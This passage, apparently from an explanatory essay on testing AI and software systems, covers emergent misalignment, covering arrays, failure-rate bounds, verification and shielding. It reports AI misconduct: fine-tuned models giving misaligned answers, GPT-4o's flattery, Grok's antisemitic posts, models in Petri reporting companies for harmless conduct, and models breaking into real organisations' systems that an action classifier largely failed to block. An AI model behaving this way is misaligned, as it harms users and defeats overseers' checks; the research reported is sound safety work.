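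In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained base models, which had no prior training as assistants, on examples of secure or insecure code and varied the labels on the two speakers. When the labels were "User" and "Assistant", insecure code led to misaligned answers 58 per cent of the time. When they were "User_1" and "User_2", the rate was under 6 per cent. With secure code, it was below 3 per cent under either pair of labels. Labelling the writer of the insecure code as the assistant apparently made the model much more likely to misbehave when it later played the assistant.

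The leading explanation is that harmful behaviours on different subjects share internal features, so when training on bad code strengthens a feature, it also strengthens that feature in conversation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning and found a "toxic persona" feature that controlled the effect more strongly than any other. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

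In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) adjusted single features in four open models. This made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time and brought misaligned models back almost to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found recurring stories of villains and domination.

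The 20 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often such a model would cause harm in practice, because the researchers selected the questions and GPT-4o judged the answers. The model also gave misaligned answers more often when the researchers asked it to answer as a Python string, a format closer to the training data. A tester who used only ordinary chat questions could therefore underestimate the problem or miss it.

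Misalignment can also pass from one model to another through reused outputs. In an experiment from *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a GPT-4.1 model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code generated sequences of numbers. Training another model on those sequences could make it misaligned too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Removing the obvious signs of a habit from reused outputs, as OpenAI did with creature words, may therefore leave part of the habit behind.

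### Separate improvements that added up to flattery

Developers often test changes to a chatbot one at a time and then combine them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each had "looked beneficial individually". One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

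If so, the main signal was outweighed, much as frost was in the sprinkler's weighted sum, and testing the changes one at a time could have missed the problem. But OpenAI calls its account an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed the changes one by one.

OpenAI also tested the combined model before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the company released it. Users' approval was a poor safeguard. Wu and colleagues describe experiments with 2,405 people in which validating advice made participants surer that they were right and less willing to repair conflicts, yet they preferred and trusted the assistants that gave it.

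By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began a rollback to the previous model that took about 24 hours. It also said it would add sycophancy tests and treat behaviour or personality problems as grounds for blocking a release.

### Three lines in Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, sometimes without prompting from users. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update the night before had accidentally restored a set of old instructions. The company ran experiments and identified three lines as responsible. One described Grok as not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The other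 two instructed it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

Instructions to match a post's tone and be engaging would look routine for a social media bot. According to xAI, they led Grok to reinforce the hatred in a thread full of hate speech instead of refusing to respond. One of Grok's instructions was more openly provocative. The faulty update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, removed the old instructions and reorganised the system.

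xAI gave no figures for how much each line contributed, and the lines may not have been the whole cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the preceding holiday weekend the company had also told Grok, in its public instructions, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Czopek thinks Grok's training probably contributed too.

### Combinations made before the conversation starts

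The GPT-4o and Grok episodes resemble interaction failures in that several influences combined, most of which looked harmless alone, but they differ in where the influences combined. The sprinkler's conditions combine while it is running, so it stops icing the path as soon as the soil is moist or the frost lifts. GPT-4o's changes combined during training, so the flattery appeared in ordinary conversations, where people noticed it within days but could not remove any of its causes. Fixing such a fault requires restoring an older model or retraining, and the references to goblins continued after the personality that produced them was gone.

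Grok's case is closer to the sprinkler's. The lines that combined were in the prompt, where xAI could delete them. xAI said the worst replies also depended on what people had already posted in the thread.

The bird-name experiment fits the pattern least well, since a single small dataset was enough to produce the effect. Emergent misalignment does involve a combination, but it is within the training examples, where the code must be insecure and the user must not have asked for insecure code.

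### Predicting the spread

Several methods from 2026 try to predict how far a habit will spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five open models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject, then tested them on others. They converted each rate to a position on a bell curve, so that 16 per cent becomes −1, 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes 1. On this scale, the rates on two subjects lie close to a straight line:

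rate on the new subject = α + β × rate on the trained subject

Different models followed roughly the same line for a given pair of subjects. For each model, a line fitted to the others typically accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in unsafe answers and 94 per cent of the variation in sycophancy. Training for less time or with smaller adjustments mostly moved a model along the line, so it reduced how far the habit spread only by weakening the habit itself.

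Training only some of the layers did alter the slope for unsafe answers. After training on bad medical advice, the slope for do-it-yourself questions was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 50 per cent of medical questions and 16 per cent of do-it-yourself questions, and more training raises the medical rate to 84 per cent. The do-it-yourself rate would rise to about 36 per cent with a slope of 0.63 and about 26 per cent with a slope of 0.37. Sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained.

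A developer can use such a line only after choosing the second subject and measuring it in other models. The line would not have given anyone a reason to ask a model trained on bird names how many US states there are.

Before training, Zhao and colleagues measured how far the model's internal activity under each training prompt was from its activity with no system prompt. Across 120 fine-tuned models and four habits, habits tended to spread less widely when this distance was greater, with average correlations between distance and narrowness of spread of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. They say the measure ranks prompts by likely spread but does not estimate how far a particular habit will spread.

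A model's internal activity is a much better guide than written descriptions to how training on one value will affect others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on single values from a list of 66 and measured how this changed their adherence to the others. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values had a correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effects. Similarity in the model's internal activity when it applied the values had a correlation of 0.45, and the best possible score for a method of this kind was about 0.89.

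Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict side effects from the training data alone. They averaged the internal activity that the data produced in a copy of the model not yet trained on it, added this average to the model's activity while it answered test questions, and checked how its answers changed. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each subject as its favourite. The training data appeared unrelated to these subjects.

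| Subject | Before training (%) | Predicted (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The first two predictions are close. The third has the right direction but misses most of the change, and the fourth has the wrong direction. The researchers also tried several strengths for the added activity and reported the best result. A developer who didn't yet know the outcome might be unable to pick that strength. Still, a keyword search and a review of the data by GPT-4o had detected nothing.

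*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning may also indicate which questions will later draw misaligned answers. But a prediction for one version of a model may not hold for the next. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes applying the same insecure-code training to copies of a model saved at different points in its original training. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the change reversed repeatedly from one copy to the next.

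## Testing combinations of inputs

Testing every combination of 30 on/off inputs would take more than a billion tests, but eight tests are enough to cover every combination of values for any two inputs, because each test includes 435 pairs. Software engineers use such lists of tests, called covering arrays, which can also cover triples or larger groups of inputs.

### Building a covering array

Suppose the sprinkler has four on/off inputs: dry soil, frost, the holiday setting and newly sown seed. Testing every combination would take 16 runs. This array, which the US standards agency NIST uses as an introductory example, covers every combination of settings for any two inputs in five runs.

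| Test | Dry soil | Frost | Holiday | New seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off | On |
| 5 | On | On | On | Off |

To build the set of five tests, the tester leaves every input off in test 1. In the other four tests, each input is off once and on three times, and no two inputs are off in the same test. Any two inputs are therefore both off in test 1 and both on in two of the later tests. In the remaining two tests, each is off once while the other is on.

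If the frost cut-out fails only in holiday mode, the path ices over in test 5. The tests catch this fault partly by luck, because it depends on three inputs and the array is only guaranteed to cover pairs. Four inputs form four triples, each with eight possible settings, for a total of 32, and the five tests cover only 20 of them. Eight tests can cover all 32 if the tester uses every combination in which an even number of inputs is on. This works because, whatever the settings of any three inputs, the tester can set the fourth to make the number that are on even.

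The recipe for pairs also covers ten inputs in six tests. All inputs are off in the first test, and each input is on in a different set of three of the other five. There are ten ways to choose three tests from five, one for each input. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) gives a formula for the smallest possible array for pairs, but mathematicians know the exact minimum for triples in only a few cases. One is ten inputs, which need 12 tests. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a NIST guide, prints a 13-test array for that case and also gives array sizes for a control panel with 34 switches.

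| On/off inputs | All combinations | Tests for every pair | Tests for every triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 6 | 12 (NIST lists 13) |
| 34 | 17 billion | 8 | 33 |

For *n* inputs with *v* values each, the number of tests needed to cover every group of *t* inputs grows in proportion to *v*^*t* × log *n*. The number of tests therefore rises much faster with the size of the groups than with the number of inputs. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker (2008), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, give an example with 20 inputs of five values each, where covering every triple takes 444 tests and covering every group of four takes 3,019. With 30 inputs, covering every group of four takes 3,749 tests, only 24 per cent more than with 20.

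Even with this method, very large systems can have too many versions to test. The Linux kernel has more than 12,000 options, and *Feature-Interaction Aware Configuration Prioritization for Configurable Code* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) reports that covering groups of six options can leave as many as 500,000 versions to check. One Linux bug occurs only when two options are on and two others are off. To find such bugs sooner, the researchers searched the code for places where one option removes something that another uses, and tested the most suspicious versions first. In 78 per cent of cases, a faulty version was among the first three on their list, compared with 26 per cent when the order was random.

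### How many inputs a failure needs

Covering arrays are useful only if most failures involve few inputs. Researchers at NIST and elsewhere therefore examined software failures and counted how many inputs had to take particular values to trigger each one. The table, from Kuhn and colleagues, shows the percentage of failures that needed no more than the given number of inputs.

| Inputs needed | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database | Network security | Aircraft collision avoidance |
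|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 | Not reported |
| Up to 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 | 53 |
| Up to 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 | 74 |
| Up to 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 | 89 |
| Up to 5 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Up to 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The medical figures come from 15 years of product recalls, and the NASA figures from bugs that developers found while building and testing the database. According to NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, the faults in five of the six studies occurred naturally. In the sixth, researchers at Siemens had planted faults in 41 copies of a module that helps aircraft avoid collisions. The module has 12 inputs, and covering groups of two to six inputs took 17,000 tests. Tests covering pairs found 53 per cent of the faults, and tests covering groups of up to five found them all.

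NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls such testing "effectively exhaustive". If no failure needs more than six inputs, testing every group of six is as good as testing everything. It also states, on the same page, that finding every defect is not guaranteed. The studies could include only failures that somebody had noticed or planted, so a fault that needs nine inputs would not appear in the table if those nine had never occurred together.

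Kuhn and colleagues also suspect that failures remaining after testing and use tend to take more inputs to trigger, because developers fix the simpler ones first. Their figures give this only mixed support. The network software and the medical devices were both already in use, but a single input was enough to trigger 17 per cent of the software's failures and 66 per cent of the devices'.

The method also requires the tester to reduce each input to a few representative values. For a door lock that behaves differently between 9 am and 5 pm, the tester does not need to try all 1,440 minutes of the day, because the specification identifies the minutes that matter. The tester must also know the right response in every test. For the aircraft module, the researchers wrote a formal specification, and a program calculated the expected responses from it.

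### Inputs without names

These requirements are much harder to meet for a trained network. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that failures in conventional programs need few inputs because the programs make decisions with few variables. Of 7,685 conditions in aircraft software, 74 per cent contained one variable and 98 per cent contained no more than three. A network has no such short conditions, and one unit may add up hundreds of numbers. The image classifier with 10,000 weights changed its answer only when thousands of pixels shifted together.

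A network also has no written boundary, such as 9 am, to show which values belong together. Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* that small changes in context can produce large changes in the output of generative models. Testers therefore have to come up with the factors themselves, such as blur, brightness or spelling mistakes, and a covering array guarantees no coverage of any factor they leave out.

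*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes three other ways to test combinations. DeepCT tracks which combinations of neurons the tests have activated, but this may take too much computing for large models. LV-CIT covers combinations of the labels that can apply to one image, so it targets mistakes such as those that arise when certain objects appear together. CIT4DNN divides a compressed description of the possible images into regions and covers combinations of those regions. However, activating more combinations does not necessarily reveal more faults, and later research found that increasing neuron coverage can fail to do so.

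In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how well covering arrays find failures in models that answer questions about photographs. For each of 1,500 questions, they prepared five kinds of change to the image, such as blur, and five to the text, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. This gave every question 20 altered images, 20 altered texts and 400 combinations of the two. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model, correctly answered "black" with either a slightly blurred image or a few wrong characters in the question, but answered "brown" with both.

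Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 questions correctly in their original form and under all 40 single changes, but it failed on 28.7 per cent of them under at least one combination of changes. Qwen3-VL failed on 25.8 per cent of 658 such questions. Fewer than 0.6 per cent of the combined tests failed, but the failures were spread over many questions. Qwen2.5-VL failed about seven of the 400 combinations for each affected question. When the researchers repeated the failed tests, about 90 per cent failed again, so chance explains few of the failures.

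They then compared ways of choosing just 25 of the 400 combinations. The table shows what percentage of the vulnerable questions each method found.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 43 | 44 |
| Covering arrays for pairs | 53 | 57 |
| Strongest changes first | 65 | 68 |
| Order learned from other models | 80 | 80 |

Each test in the covering arrays had four factors: the kind and strength of the image change, and the kind and strength of the text change. The arrays included every pair of values, but a failure often depended on all four, and covering every group of four would take all 400 tests. Trying the strongest changes first worked better, but a question that passed all 25 of the strongest combinations still had an 11 to 14 per cent chance of failing a milder one. This can happen because a milder text change may alter different letters from a stronger one.

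The best method tried the combinations that had most often caused other models to fail. This takes little effort for a developer who already has results from earlier models, but collecting them from scratch takes hundreds of thousands of queries. The method also missed a fifth of the vulnerable questions.

### Predicting combinations from pairs

Testers may be able to estimate the effect of large combinations without running them. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) applied three kinds of change to images or text, each at one of six levels from none to severe. This gives 216 combinations, of which 125 involve all three changes. They ran the other 91 and trained a simple statistical model on the results to predict accuracy under the 125.

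The robot tests with pairs of changes showed that changes often interact, so multiplying the accuracies under each change is often not enough to predict accuracy under a combination. The statistical model can also allow for pairs that reduce accuracy by more or less than multiplication predicts. Across five tasks, its estimates for combinations of three and four changes had an aggregate error of less than 7 per cent and required 60 to 80 per cent fewer runs of the classifier. When all three changes were fairly severe, the error reached 11 percentage points on one task.

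These predictions are averages, so they can miss failures caused by particular combinations of inputs. In Wan and Wang's experiment, the average failure rate was below 1 per cent, but more than a quarter of the questions had a weakness. Even a good estimate of the average would have given little warning of this.

### Checking the training data

Engineers can also count combinations in the training data before they train a system. Combination coverage is the share of possible pairs, or larger groups, that occur in the data at least once. In CoinRun, a place could have a coin or not, and could be at the right-hand end of the level or not, which gives four combinations. The original training levels included only two of them, a coin at the end and no coin elsewhere, so pair coverage was 50 per cent even though every individual value appeared. Engineers who calculated this figure would have had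 a warning before the agent ran past a coin.

The camera experiment with the robot arm shows how rough a guide this is. Training at first covered two of the four pairs of camera position and instruction. Adding a third object, filmed from both positions, brought coverage to four of six. The researchers tested the two missing pairs, and success on them rose sharply even though they were still missing from training.

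Full coverage is not enough either. A single level with a coin in the middle counts as much toward coverage as a thousand such levels, but the agent would learn far less from it.

### What a clean record proves

Covering arrays look for faults on purpose. Testers can instead run a system on ordinary inputs and ask how high its failure rate could be if nothing goes wrong. If it fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper limit on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

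(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. One failure in *n* trials raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would need to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

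That distance seemed out of reach then, but today's fleets could realistically cover it. Waymo reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025. Even with no deaths, that mileage would only have shown that the death rate was below about 2.4 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the human rate. But in January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, and one person died. Whether such a crash should count against the driverless car is a matter of judgement, and with so few deaths, that judgement greatly affects the result. Injuries are much more common, so the same mileage supports firmer conclusions about them.

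Cruise's cars had driven roughly five million miles before the dragging accident. Under the rule, even a clean record over that distance would only have ruled out rates above one accident in 1.7 million miles. Cruise estimated a far lower rate for the fault, so a fleet with the fault could easily have driven that far without an accident.

The calculation is also valid only if the system and its surroundings stay the same. A software update can introduce a new fault, so strictly the count of miles should restart after each update. Developers reasonably give some weight to miles driven with earlier versions, but the 3/*n* rule doesn't determine how much. Miles driven in dry, sunny Phoenix also don't put an upper limit on the failure rate in snow.

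### Searching for failures

Ordinary driving is an inefficient test because nearly every mile is uneventful. Simulation lets engineers concentrate on dangerous situations. In 2023, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues trained the other vehicles in a simulation to create hazards for a driverless car, then corrected the results for how rarely those hazards arise. This cut the driving needed to estimate a crash rate by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. But this kind of testing can vary only what its designers put into the simulation. If they never included towed vehicles, it would not find a failure like Waymo's two collisions with the towed pickup.

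Developers test language models in a similar way, using one model to look for failures in another. Petri, a tool Anthropic released in October 2025, starts from a short description of a situation. An auditor model plays the user and simulates any software the tested model tries to use, adapting as the conversation develops. A third model then scores the transcript. In a trial with 111 descriptions and 14 models, some models tried to report a company for wrongdoing even when its conduct was plainly harmless, such as putting clean water into the sea. The models may have been responding to familiar signs of a scandal without working out whether anyone would be harmed.

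Such an audit can explore many more conversations than people could write. People still have to choose the starting descriptions, however, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Because the auditor tries to elicit failures, the share of its conversations that go wrong does not show how often ordinary conversations will go wrong.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to estimate how a language model will behave across many more queries than a developer can test. A model has some probability of giving a harmful response to a query even if it doesn't give one when tested. Researchers estimate this probability for each query in a sample, then measure how the highest probability rises as the sample grows.

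| Queries | Highest chance of a harmful response |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 1 in 1,000 |

In this made-up example, the highest chance of a harmful response from any one query rises tenfold whenever the number of queries does. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the points form a straight line, which the researchers extend to larger numbers of queries. None of the 10,000 tested queries would be likely to produce a harmful response, but the researchers would forecast that a million queries would probably include a much riskier one. In the paper's experiments, the forecasts could predict harmful behaviour for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as the researchers had used to make them.

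The forecast is reliable only if past queries are representative of future ones, and the paper expresses the hope that they will be for many kinds of risk. But if people start using a model for a new purpose, or someone discovers a new way to manipulate it, the dangerous queries may not follow the forecast trend.

### Combinations that nobody uses yet

Some of this effort can be wasted, because a failure matters only if its combination of inputs occurs in use. Internet Explorer does not run on Linux, for example, and tools for building covering arrays let the tester exclude such pairs. Kuhn and colleagues point out that deleting the tests that contain impossible pairs would be a mistake, because each test also contains other pairs that the array may not cover anywhere else. The tool has to build a new array without the excluded pairs.

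Identifying combinations that are possible but will never occur is much harder. Kuhn and colleagues describe a pattern familiar to developers of large systems, in which parts that have worked for months suddenly fail when usage jumps, even though the program hasn't changed. New customers may have unusual combinations of details in their accounts, or run the software on a different mix of equipment. Testing only the combinations in last year's records would miss these failures.

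Rare combinations also matter because a widely used system has so many conversations. Suppose a chatbot passes 10,000 tests drawn at random from its users' conversations. By the 3/*n* rule, it could still fail in as many as three of every 10,000 conversations. At a million conversations a day, that would be up to 300 daily failures. To show that the rate was no more than one a day, the developer would need three million tests without a failure, and would have to judge every response correctly.

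## Ways to catch a bad response before it is carried out

A test shows how a system responds in one situation, so even millions of successful tests can show only that it rarely fails. A mathematical proof can cover every situation in a range. Engineers can also check each action just before the system takes it, or build a system that predicts the results of its actions.

### Proving how a network will respond

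ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that tells unmanned aircraft which way to turn. Its designers used a model of how encounters unfold to work out good advice in advance, then stored that advice in a lookup table, so the aircraft only has to react. The table takes up more than two gigabytes, which raised doubts about whether it would fit in the certified computers that aircraft carry. The developers therefore explored replacing it with 45 small neural networks that together need less than three megabytes.

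Each network takes five measurements: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both. It scores five pieces of advice, and the system gives the one with the lowest score. "Clear of conflict" means the aircraft can stay on course, and the other four are weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system chooses among the 45 networks based on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height.

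The developers of an earlier version had run 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the measurements vary continuously, so no number of simulations can cover them all. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) described a way to prove facts about whole ranges of measurements. The method relies on the networks' units being simple. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Once it is known which units pass on zero, the network is just a weighted sum of its inputs.

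Suppose a network has one input, *x*, between −1 and 1. Unit A passes on *x* if *x* is positive, unit B passes on −*x* if *x* is negative, and the output is their sum. An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

1. Each unit can reach 1, so a rough calculation allows a sum of 2 and proves nothing.
2. If A is on, *x* is positive, so B is off. The output is *x*, which is at most 1.
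3. If A is off, the output is −*x*, which is also at most 1.

The output is below 1.5 in both cases, so the property holds for every possible *x*. The rough calculation failed because it allowed both units to be at 1 together, which cannot happen.

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which gives up to 2^300 on/off cases, far too many to check. Reluplex splits the problem into cases only when it can't make progress otherwise. Fixing about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the rest. The search ends with a proof, an input that violates the property, or no answer in the time allowed. Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, including these:

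| Situation | Required response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| Similar | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | Proved for 1 network, violated in 35 |
| Other aircraft directly ahead (two versions) | Never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
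| Other aircraft near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Proved for the one network tested |
| Large difference in height | Never a strong turn | No answer for the one network tested |
| Large difference in height, previous advice "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Violated in the one network tested |

Both violations occurred on combinations of inputs that included the previous advice. The 35 networks tended strongly to repeat that advice, so a network that had just recommended a turn could recommend another even when the other aircraft was far away. The researchers judged this acceptable. In the "weak left" violation, the network disagreed with the original table on an input. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers said that retraining would address it.

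These proofs have limits. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, and the researchers monitored the rounding errors but could not guarantee that they never affected a result. The properties also concern single pieces of advice, whereas a collision results from a whole sequence, so a policy can satisfy every property on the list and still let aircraft collide. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the aircraft and the networks together. They grouped similar situations into cells and worked backwards from collisions to find which cells could lead to them. When this failed to prove safety, they made the cells finer until they found encounters in which the original networks let the aircraft collide.

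### How large a network can engineers verify?

An ACAS Xu network has only about 13,000 connection strengths. The leading tools can now prove some properties of image classifiers with millions. There is no single maximum size, because the range of inputs matters as much as the network. Each unit that can switch on or off within that range can double the number of cases to check. If an image can change only slightly, most units can't switch, so few cases remain. Proofs about large image networks therefore usually cover small changes to one particular picture.

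Researchers compare tools for verifying neural networks in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, with 16 regular sets of problems and 9 extended ones. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round, which again compared speed and the ability to handle large problems. Large language models are hard to verify because they have billions of connection strengths and accept almost any text. Even a much faster tool would have no complete property to prove, because nobody can yet write down precisely what a harmful answer is.

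### A check that runs alongside the system

If engineers can't prove that a policy is safe, they may still be able to prove that a simpler check will stop its dangerous actions. In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied this idea to reinforcement learning and called it shielding. The designer calculates a set of states from which the system can always stay safe. While the system runs, the shield allows any action that keeps the system in that set and replaces any other action with a safe one.

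Suppose a hospital cart travels at 2 metres a second and can slow down by at least 1 metre a second every second, so it needs at most 2 metres to stop. A shield checks the cart's distance from obstacles ten times a second, and the cart covers 0.2 metres between checks. If the nearest obstacle is at least 2.2 metres away, the shield lets the cart continue, because it will still have 2 metres left at the next check. Otherwise the shield applies the brakes. A cart that has room to stop at one check will therefore have room to stop at every later check, whatever action its learned policy selects.

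That proof depends on the figure for braking. A wet floor weakens the cart's braking, and so does a downhill ramp.

| Floor | Slowing per second | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Dry and level | 1.5 m/s | 1.33 m |
| Wet and level | 1.1 m/s | 1.82 m |
| Dry ramp | 1.1 m/s | 1.82 m |
| Wet ramp | 0.7 m/s | 2.86 m |

A designer who tested the wet floor and the ramp separately would conclude that 2 metres is always enough. But on a wet ramp, a cart that starts braking 2.1 metres from a bed will hit it at about 1 metre a second. The shield therefore has its own interaction failure of order two, meaning that it takes a combination of two conditions to trigger it. The designer could assume much weaker brakes, but the cart would then stop for obstacles that pose no danger. The shield also needs a fallback that is safe in every situation it covers. Cruise's software treated pulling over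 as a cautious response, but pulling over was disastrous when a person was under the car.

Checks on language models can fail in a similar way, and they don't come with a proof. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has an automatic mode in which a classifier checks each action the model proposes and can block it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of several incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The exercises had run without this classifier, so the company tested it on the records of three incidents. It would have blocked 66 per cent of the actions in one, 55 per cent in another and only 7 per cent in the third. The third record looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, and the classifier is instructed not to block the intended activities of such exercises. That exception is reasonable when the targets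 are artificial, but it may have caused the classifier to miss an exercise whose targets had become real.

### Habits and goals in animals

Psychologists can test whether an animal is acting from habit or for the sake of a result. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food pellets. They then let some of the rats eat the pellets away from the lever and made them ill afterwards, so that these rats came to avoid the pellets. When all the rats were given the lever again, it no longer delivered anything, and the rats that had been made ill pressed it less than the others. Because no pellets came, they could not have learned during the test that pressing now had a bad result. They must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are bad.

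In 1982, Adams found that longer training removed this effect. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the illness, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing because the response had become a habit. Researchers have had trouble showing the same shift in people, and Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts in 2018.

The same contrast exists in reinforcement learning. A model-free program stores an estimate of how good pressing is, while a model-based program stores what pressing leads to and calculates the value of pressing when needed. Suppose a pellet is worth 1 before the illness and −1 after it.

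| Program | Value of pressing before | Value after, with no further pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 1 (stored) | 1 (still stored) |
| Model-based | 1 (pellet certain, worth 1) | −1 (pellet certain, worth −1) |

The model-free program has to press the lever and receive bad pellets, perhaps many times, before its estimate of the action's value falls below zero. Repeated mistakes are harmless with a lever, but some actions can't be tried again. In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that brains use both model-free and model-based methods and rely on whichever gives the less uncertain answer.

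### What looking ahead adds, and what it inherits

Predicting an action's effects before taking it can prevent interaction failures, because a few facts about cause and effect cover many combinations of inputs. Suppose a sprinkler's controller is programmed with the facts that opening the valve wets the path, that water freezes below zero and that ice on the path is bad. It can infer that it should not water in a dry frost, even if it has never encountered one. The holiday setting and the newly sown seed don't change the conclusion, because neither affects whether water freezes.

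But the controller will predict a greener lawn and open the valve if its model of the garden omits the path. Cruise's and Waymo's cars also made predictions before acting, but they hit a pedestrian and a towed pickup, respectively, after wrongly predicting how each would move.

Choosing the best-looking plan can make such errors worse. Suppose ten plans are all worth 0, and the planner's estimate of each has a typical error of 1. The plan with the highest estimate will look worth about 1.5. With 1,000 plans, it will look worth about 3.2. The planner tends to pick plans whose value its model overestimates, and comparing more plans gives it more chances to find one.

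Looking ahead also takes time, so a system needs a way to choose which actions to examine. Yudkowsky gives the example of dropping a refrigerator from a third-floor window. An AI may know that heavy objects fall and that falling objects injure people, yet still drop the refrigerator if it gives this no more thought than opening a bottle of Coke. People recognise such actions as dangerous from their immediate features, before working out who might be below, so an association often prompts them to look ahead. Yudkowsky suggests a similar quick check for AI, such as one based on how much matter an action affects, followed by a fuller examination of any action it flags.

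A quick check like this can miss harm done through many small actions. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that damages its whole memory through a million tiny decisions, each too minor to examine. He expected designers to solve this problem almost automatically but thought it unwise to count on that.

### The AI that answers "six"

Some critics worried that an AI would turn a useful means into a habit and then pursue it where it made no sense. Yudkowsky answered them in 2001 with an example of a mistake that a human would be unlikely to make. For eight weeks, a programmer asks an AI the time at various times between 6:22 and 6:53 in the evening. One day the programmer asks at 7:13, and the AI answers "Six-thirteen". It has read the minutes correctly but given the hour out of habit.

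Yudkowsky argued that this kind of error should not cause much alarm:

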